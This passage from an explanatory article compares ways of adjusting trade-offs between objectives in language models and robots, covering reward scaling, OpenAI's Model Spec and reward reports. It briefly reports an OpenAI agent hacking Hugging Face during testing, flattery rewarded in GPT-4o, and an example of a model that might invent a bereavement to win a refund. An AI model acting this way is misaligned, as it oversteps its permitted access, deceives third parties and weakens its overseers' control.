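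For each training prompt, the software picks weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and has the model write several answers. It uses the same weights to combine the rewards for those answers, then updates both adapters. Training starts with equal weights and gradually moves towards the extremes.

The researchers compared LambdaMix with other methods on more recent models. For Qwen3.5-9B, this table compares LambdaMix with a model trained to follow weights written in the prompt. The 11 settings range from all weight on harmlessness to all weight on helpfulness.

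| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range of helpfulness scores | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Changes in the wrong direction, out of 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypervolume | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Karouzos and Aletras's own version of MOC responded even less than the prompt-based model in the table. MOC came closer to LambdaMix on the smaller Qwen3-4B, with a helpfulness range of 0.58 compared with 0.79. They point out that a prompt-based model has to learn what the written numbers mean, while LambdaMix changes the parameters directly.

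These results are hard to reconcile with *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where a prompt-based model matched or outperformed methods that merge several models. The studies used different models, training algorithms and ways of choosing practice weights, and Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO. So weights in the prompt can work well, but how well they work seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the model to use them.

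At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both objectives than all ten models trained for fixed weights, even though an adjustable policy usually gives up some performance. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that chooses between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness than LambdaMix.

### Combining models during generation

The third approach combines the trained models' predictions without changing the models themselves. When there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, an exact formula gives the combined prediction.

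It follows from the earlier formula for a language model's optimal policy. If π_i is the best policy for reward R_i, π_ref is the reference model, y is an answer and ∝ means "proportional to", that formula is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R_i(y)/β)

Dividing by the reference model's probability gives

e^(R_i(y)/β) ∝ π_i(y) / π_ref(y)

so the trained policy reveals what its reward was, up to a constant. The best policy for a weighted sum of two rewards is

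π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^((w1·R_1(y) + w2·R_2(y))/β)

∝ π_ref(y) · (π_1(y)/π_ref(y))^w1 · (π_2(y)/π_ref(y))^w2

The weights add up to 1, so the reference probabilities cancel:

π_w(y) ∝ π_1(y)^w1 · π_2(y)^w2

To combine the policies, we raise each policy's probability to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale, so we no longer need the reward models.

Suppose there are two possible answers. The helpful policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first answer gets √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 and the second gets √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43.

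A simple average would give almost the same result, 0.55 and 0.45. The two rules differ more when one policy gives an answer a probability near zero. If the helpful policy gives a dangerous answer a 50% chance and the harmless policy gives it 0.1%, a simple average gives it about 25%, but the product rule gives it only 3%.

The formula assumes that both policies are optimal for their rewards and were trained with the same reference model and the same β. It also applies to whole answers, so rescaling would require adding up the results for every answer the model could write, which is impossible in practice. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the rule one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their method, multi-objective decoding, repeatedly adds the token with the highest weighted product to the answer.

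This is an approximation, because the value of a token depends on what can follow it. Suppose both policies open with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "No", they always continue in the same way. After "Yes", one policy chooses continuation X 99% of the time and Y 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Applied one token at a time, the rule gives "Yes" a 50% chance, because it selects the opening before the policies disagree. Applied to whole answers, it gives "Yes" only about a 17% chance, because one of the policies almost never gives "Yes" followed by X and the other almost never gives "Yes" followed by Y.

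In tests on Llama-2-7B, Shi and colleagues' method achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging parameters when three objectives had equal weight. It did worse than models retrained for each combination when the trade-off was between harmlessness and humour. The models it combines can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Giving an objective a negative weight steers the output away from it. But every model must process every token, so three objectives take roughly three times the computation.

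*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by giving one model a separate output layer for each objective. The layers share the rest of the network, and the software mixes their predictions according to the weight given to each objective. Using two output layers increased the time per answer by 13% and memory use by 7%.

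However, the shared network seems to narrow the choice of trade-offs. On mathematics problems, the layer trained for accuracy scored 73.5% for accuracy and 0.87 for how engaging its explanations were, while the layer trained for engagement scored 72.7% and 0.88. Both were far more engaging than the original model, which scored 0.50, but switching between them hardly changed either score.

Shen and colleagues got a wider range of results when they left the original model unchanged and used a second model to score several candidates for each step of the solution. Choosing the steps with the best accuracy scores raised the share of correct answers from 68.5% to 79.9% and lowered engagement from 0.51 to 0.46. Choosing the steps with the best engagement scores raised engagement to 0.72. This search took about four times as long as picking among the candidates at random.

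### When reward scores have different scales

When a method scores candidates with several reward models, the scores also lack a common unit. If one model's scores span ten points and another's span one, and the two are weighted equally, the first model's scores will determine almost every choice.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary in a system that adjusts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next part of the answer, and three adapters score them. Within each group of candidates, the typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, a candidate with a typical lead in honesty would therefore lose to one with only a fifth of a typical lead in harmlessness. The researchers calculate that honesty would then have about 9% of the influence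 instead of a third.

Swiss-Knife rescales each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread:

rescaled score = (score − average) / spread

It then applies the weights, compares the candidates in pairs and picks one at random, with better candidates more likely to be chosen. The next table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers switched off the rescaling.

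| Score from an AI judge | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Safety | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Honesty fell the most and safety hardly changed, as expected from the spreads. But the test somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it also removed the rescaling between the reward scores and the pairwise comparison results.

Rescaling improved the answers, but changing the weights still had little effect on them. The correlation between an objective's weight and its score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.65, lower than the 0.69 it reached at some mixed settings. The overall balance of scores varied about as much across the seven settings as it did for the original model, which does not use the weights. Swiss-Knife had the best overall score of the six methods compared,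 but this evidence suggests it is a poor way to adjust the trade-offs between objectives.

The rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If all seven candidates are almost equally honest, dividing by the tiny spread makes the remaining differences in honesty look as important as any others. LambdaMix rescales rewards in a similar way during training, which raised its hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B from 0.85 to 0.87. Karouzos and Aletras note that the model may then no longer be maximising a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards.

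### Treating objectives as players in a game

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces another way to combine scores, called CAGE, which models the choice of each token as a game with one player per objective. A player can add points to any token, from zero up to its own weighted score for that token. More points make the token more likely, but the player loses the points it added if the model picks that token. If two objectives favour the same token, each player can therefore lose fewer points by leaving the other to add some of them. The software solves the game over the 50 most likely tokens before it picks one.

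Chen and colleagues present this as an alternative to combining all objectives in a single sum, but they also prove that the resulting policy maximises the ordinary weighted sum with two changes. The penalty for moving away from the original model is multiplied by the number of objectives, and there is an extra penalty for making any token much less likely than before. Some of CAGE's advantage may therefore come from staying closer to the original model.

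In a test of helpfulness against harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, CAGE achieved a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for multi-objective decoding. With three objectives and Llama-2-7B, it only slightly outperformed another method, 7.26 against 7.17, and it did worse when the trade-off was between harmlessness and humour. CAGE also worked with reward models much smaller than the model they guided, using 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca.

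### Comparing the three approaches

| | Weights in the prompt | Weights in the parameters | Weights during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run | One run per objective, or one joint run for LambdaMix | One model, adapter or reward model per objective |
| Cost per answer | Normal | Normal once the parameters are mixed | From 13% more time to over ten times as much |
| Available trade-offs | Objectives and weights close to those in training | Mixtures of the trained models | Any weights, and new objectives without retraining the main model |
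| Main risk | The model may largely ignore the numbers | A mixture may not behave like a model trained for those weights | Small errors add up over many tokens, and unscaled scores distort the weights |

*Which Preferences to Train On?* compares training times for one task. MAESTRO took 9 hours on a single graphics card, Rewarded Soups took 19, and training separate models for 11 combinations of weights took 102. The time saved over training separate models shrinks if users need only two or three combinations.

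Karmakar and colleagues measured generation speeds of 24.5 tokens per second for the original model, 8.1 for multi-objective decoding and 2.1 for Swiss-Knife. At those speeds, a 500-token answer would take about 20 seconds, one minute and four minutes. The slower speeds could be acceptable for a developer who wants to try out many weights before training a final model, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

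Reliability varies more between studies than between approaches. Multi-objective decoding did well in Shi and colleagues' tests, but it came last in Karmakar and colleagues' comparison, where the model refused two-thirds of the prompts. Rewards-in-Context did well with its original reward models, but in *Which Preferences to Train On?* its results collapsed when different reward models scored the same answers. A developer would need to test any of these methods on the model they plan to adjust, with judges not used in training.

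Most of the evidence also comes from small models, and much of it from old ones. The main results for MOC, MAESTRO, multi-objective decoding and the study of objective pairs rely on models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. Swiss-Knife and Shen and colleagues used somewhat newer models of similar size. LambdaMix used the newest models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but even these are much smaller than the leading chatbots. None of the studies shows how well explicit weights would work in a frontier model, or how much they would add to a carefully written instruction.

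Explicit weights are most useful when an operator needs a consistent setting across many conversations and can measure the result. A written instruction is probably enough for a user who wants one shorter answer. Weights and written instructions can also conflict. If the weights are in the prompt, a model has to follow them alongside everything else in it, and MAESTRO suggests that this is harder when the prompt is longer. Weights in the parameters or the generation procedure apply whatever the prompt contains.

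Users may also find it hard to choose weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for advice on a sensitive political topic and would have to decide how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count. Its system predicts the weights from the question. It learns from answers that people preferred, giving more weight to the objectives on which those answers scored highly. If a preferred answer scores 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, the target weights are 73% and 27% at the standard setting.

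But a high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective mattered to the person who chose the answer. Almost any pancake recipe is harmless, so a preferred recipe may score very highly for harmlessness even if the person chose it because it was easy to follow. The system would then learn to put most weight on harmlessness for questions about pancakes.

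## What an adjustable agent leaves fixed, and who sets the rest

The designer's choice of reward still matters when users can choose the weights. A customer who moves a slider between speed and care can only choose among trade-offs that the designer made available.

### What stays with the designer

Even when users control every weight, the designer still decides at least

- which reward terms exist
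- how to measure each one
- what scale converts each measurement into points
- what range of weights users can request
- what the agent does when nobody requests anything.

A courier agent with adjustable weights for speed and care has no setting for quietness. Even with a forward-backward agent, the designer decides what the agent can perceive and what data it trains on.

The way a term is measured is easier to overlook. In PCHC, the humanoid controller from earlier, Li and colleagues gave users a single weight for saving energy. The reward behind it adds up two penalties:

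energy reward = −κ1 · Σ (torque)² − κ2 · Σ |joint speed| · |torque|

Torque is the turning force at a joint, Σ means the sum over all joints, and κ1 and κ2 (kappa) are fixed numbers. When a robot holds a half-squat still, its joints have no speed, so the second penalty is zero, but its motors are still exerting torque, so the first penalty is not. How strongly the energy setting discourages squatting therefore depends on κ1, which the user can't change. Li and colleagues warn that if the two numbers are too large, the robot may fail to stand up.

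Some of the designer's choices lie outside the reward. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out that a car told to minimise travel time will behave very differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, get through a junction or cross a city. They also describe a car whose sensors cover only the road surface, so pedestrians have to keep themselves safe. Giving safety more weight in the reward would not help this car detect them.

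### Equal weights on different scales

Suppose the courier's designer starts scoring speed out of 20 instead of 10 and leaves care out of 10. The routes themselves don't change. For a customer with equal weights, the value of a route is now

0.5 · (2 · speed) + 0.5 · care = speed + 0.5 · care

where speed is still the old score out of 10. A point of speed on the old scale now counts twice as much as a point of care.

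| Route | Old scores (speed, care) | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 2) | 6 | 11 |
| Middle | (7, 7) | 7 | 10.5 |
| Careful | (2, 10) | 6 | 7 |

The customer's slider is still in the middle, but the robot has switched from the middle route to the fast one. The customer would have to set speed to one-third and care to two-thirds to restore the old trade-off, but could not work this out from the slider.

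A designer who rescales every term to have the same spread, as Swiss-Knife does with its candidate answers, still influences how the terms are weighted, because the designer has to choose the situations in which to measure the spread. It may be clearer to state the trade-off in ordinary units, such as one minute saved for every two jolts.

### The range and the default

The range of settings users are allowed can matter more than which setting they choose within it. Across PCHC's full range, the simulated robot withstands strong pushes in as few as 62% of trials. Requiring a weight of at least 0.75 on resisting pushes would raise that minimum to about 92%, but users would lose the settings that save the most energy, so someone has to decide whether to make those settings available.

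A customer who never opens the settings gets the default, so for that customer the agent behaves as if its reward were fixed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Defaults also let people predict what a model will do without writing detailed instructions.

### Developer, business or user

The developer who trained the agent knows the most about how it behaves at different settings, and hears about failures from all its customers. But a hospital and a pizza shop need different couriers, and the developer may know little about either. Developers also have their own interests. A chatbot company, for example, might earn more if people chatted for longer. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders can't fully check this unless they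 know what goes into the reward.

On whether a sufficiently intelligent model could set the weights itself, OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. It also doesn't want its models to use OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

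The business that deploys an agent knows where it will work and can test the one setting it needs, but its interests may differ from its customers'. A delivery company saves money on every fast trip, even though a fast trip may break a customer's vase. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can ask for answers from a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity, but only in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT.

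Users know best what they want, and they live with many of the consequences of the settings they choose. But when the agent drives a car, pedestrians live with some of those consequences too, and they can't adjust the settings.

A user's request can also conflict with their own earlier instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone who has asked ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse later asks for a lava cake. OpenAI says the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than order the cake straight away or refuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that undoing an earlier rule takes considerable effort.

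The three parties can share the decision. The developer could set the widest range, a hospital could narrow it for its own couriers, and a nurse could choose within the narrower range.

### What the choice is worth

The benefit of letting users choose depends on how much their preferences differ. Suppose half of the courier's customers give speed a weight of 0.3 and the other half give it 0.7. If the robot always takes the middle route, every customer gets 7 points, measured by their own weights. If customers can choose, each gets 7.6. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, choosing raises the score from 7 to 9.2.

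Suppose that 1 customer in 100 picks the fast route somewhere crowded, and that each time this does 100 points of harm to other people. The harm averages 1 point per customer, which is more than the gain of 0.6 in the first case but less than the gain of 2.2 in the second. Many people would object to this calculation because it allows enough convenience for customers to outweigh an injury to a pedestrian. They would want a limit on what customers can choose.

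A narrower range also makes testing easier. Requiring every weight to be at least 0.1 would cut the 1,001 combinations of five weights to 126. But if users can change the weights while the agent is working, testers have to consider the changes as well as the settings. Li and colleagues demonstrated one such change in simulation, moving all the weight from resisting pushes to saving energy, and the robot remained stable. Even five settings allow 20 possible switches, and a user could make any of them at any moment while the robot is getting up.

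### Weights and limits

With a weight, enough of one thing can always make up for a loss of another, unless the weight is zero. A limit rules out some options before the comparison starts.

For a customer who gives speed a weight of 0.9, the courier's fast route is worth 9.2, the middle route 7 and the careful route 2.8. If the developer requires a score of at least 5 for care, the robot can't take the fast route and takes the middle one instead, even if the customer gives speed all the weight.

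A penalty can produce the same behaviour as a limit, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the developer instead subtracts 3 points from any route that scores below 5 for care, the fast route falls to 6.2 and the robot again takes the middle one. But if someone later doubles the scale for speed, the fast route is worth 15.2 after the penalty and the middle route 13.3, so the robot goes back to the fast route with the penalty unchanged.

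PCHC protects standing up in this weaker way. Users can't turn down the reward for standing up, which is a safeguard, but other rewards can still outweigh it because they are all added together. If an action has an advantage of +3 for energy and −2 for standing up, and all the adjustable weight is on energy, the total is +1 and training makes the action more likely. The designers therefore have to make the reward for standing up strong enough and check that the robot stands up at every setting.

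A limit that holds regardless of what the policy has learned usually needs a separate mechanism, such as a governor that cuts the courier's motor above 15 kilometres per hour. It only works for things it can measure, and it can be wrong in unusual situations, such as when a courier might need to exceed the limit to get out of the path of a lorry.

### Firm rules and open preferences in OpenAI's Model Spec

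OpenAI makes a similar division for language models in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, and uses the word to mean understanding what people are trying to achieve instead of following their words literally.

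Each principle in the Spec has one of five levels of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains who can override them:

| Level | Who can override a principle during use |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, depending on the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The business or programmer building on the model |
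| User | The user, with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The user, even without an explicit instruction if the context is clear |

A new root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct or shut it down. OpenAI wants as many instructions as possible to be guidelines, at the lowest level, to give users the most freedom. It also dropped most of its detailed rules on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because it thinks style should follow each user's language, culture and preferences.

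The model often has to infer those preferences. When it helps someone compare job offers, it can take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption clear and lets them correct it. But if someone has said they are a committed Democrat, the model should not silently slant its account of a court ruling to suit them.

Users can set limits as well as preferences. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for booking a business trip to London. It must then stay within both, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means necessary. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model must not invent a death in the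 family to get one.

Nobody has permission to override a root-level rule, but the model can still break it. The model has to learn the rule in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026 it gave several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the October update followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

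The levels also determine whose instruction takes priority, but not how much weight each value gets. Thezvi points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. The principle on controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, so some of the protection for third parties now depends on the user. The Spec's stricter safety rules still apply, and the model still needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would be unusually harmful to other people.

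### Reward reports

OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the exact training recipe, including the reward. Readers can use the Spec to compare a model's behaviour with what OpenAI intended, but not to find out which signals and weights produced that behaviour. For example, nobody could have learned from the Spec that the reward for the retired "Nerdy" personality favoured mentions of goblins.

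Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document that would record such choices. It has six parts, which might look like this for the courier:

| Part | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| System details | Who operates the robot, and the dates when this reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | Quick and gentle delivery; complaints from pedestrians, which the operator monitors but does not put in the reward |
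| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest what the robot does |
| Implementation | Speed and care each scored out of 10, how the robot measures them, and why a point of each counts the same |
| Evaluation | Results in simulation and on real streets |
| System maintenance | A review every three months, or sooner if more than 1 parcel in 500 breaks; a log of every change |

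The template includes a question about how the designers decided on the scaling of reward terms. If the courier's designer doubled the scale for speed, people could see from the log why customers with equal weights started getting the fast route. The log would also make it easier to establish who was responsible for an accident, as a fixed reward does. The template has no specific question about which weights users can change, so a report on an adjustable agent would need to add the permitted range and the default.

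Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep updating the report after deployment because some effects of a reward appear only then. A system may learn from data that its own earlier behaviour produced, as OpenAI's models did when goblins entered their training data. People outside the system may also adapt to it. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a news recommender that aims for clicks may lead editors to write more clickbait headlines. The template therefore has developers schedule reviews and list events that would trigger an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or an audit demanded by a group with the power to demand one.

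It is unclear whether any company has adopted reward reports for its own products. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the published examples themselves, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. They consulted BlenderBot's designers. Their questions included which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), sets certification as the long-term goal, with standardised reports forming part of how a system is approved in a particular field.

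OpenAI's disclosures about its rewards are more piecemeal. Its accounts of GPT-4o's flattery and of the goblin habit resemble entries in a reward report's log, but OpenAI published them only after something had gone wrong, and neither gave the weights. Companies have some reason to keep weights private, since competitors could copy them and publishers on a platform like Facebook could tailor posts to them. A company could still disclose which reward terms it uses, who can change their weights and when it last changed them.
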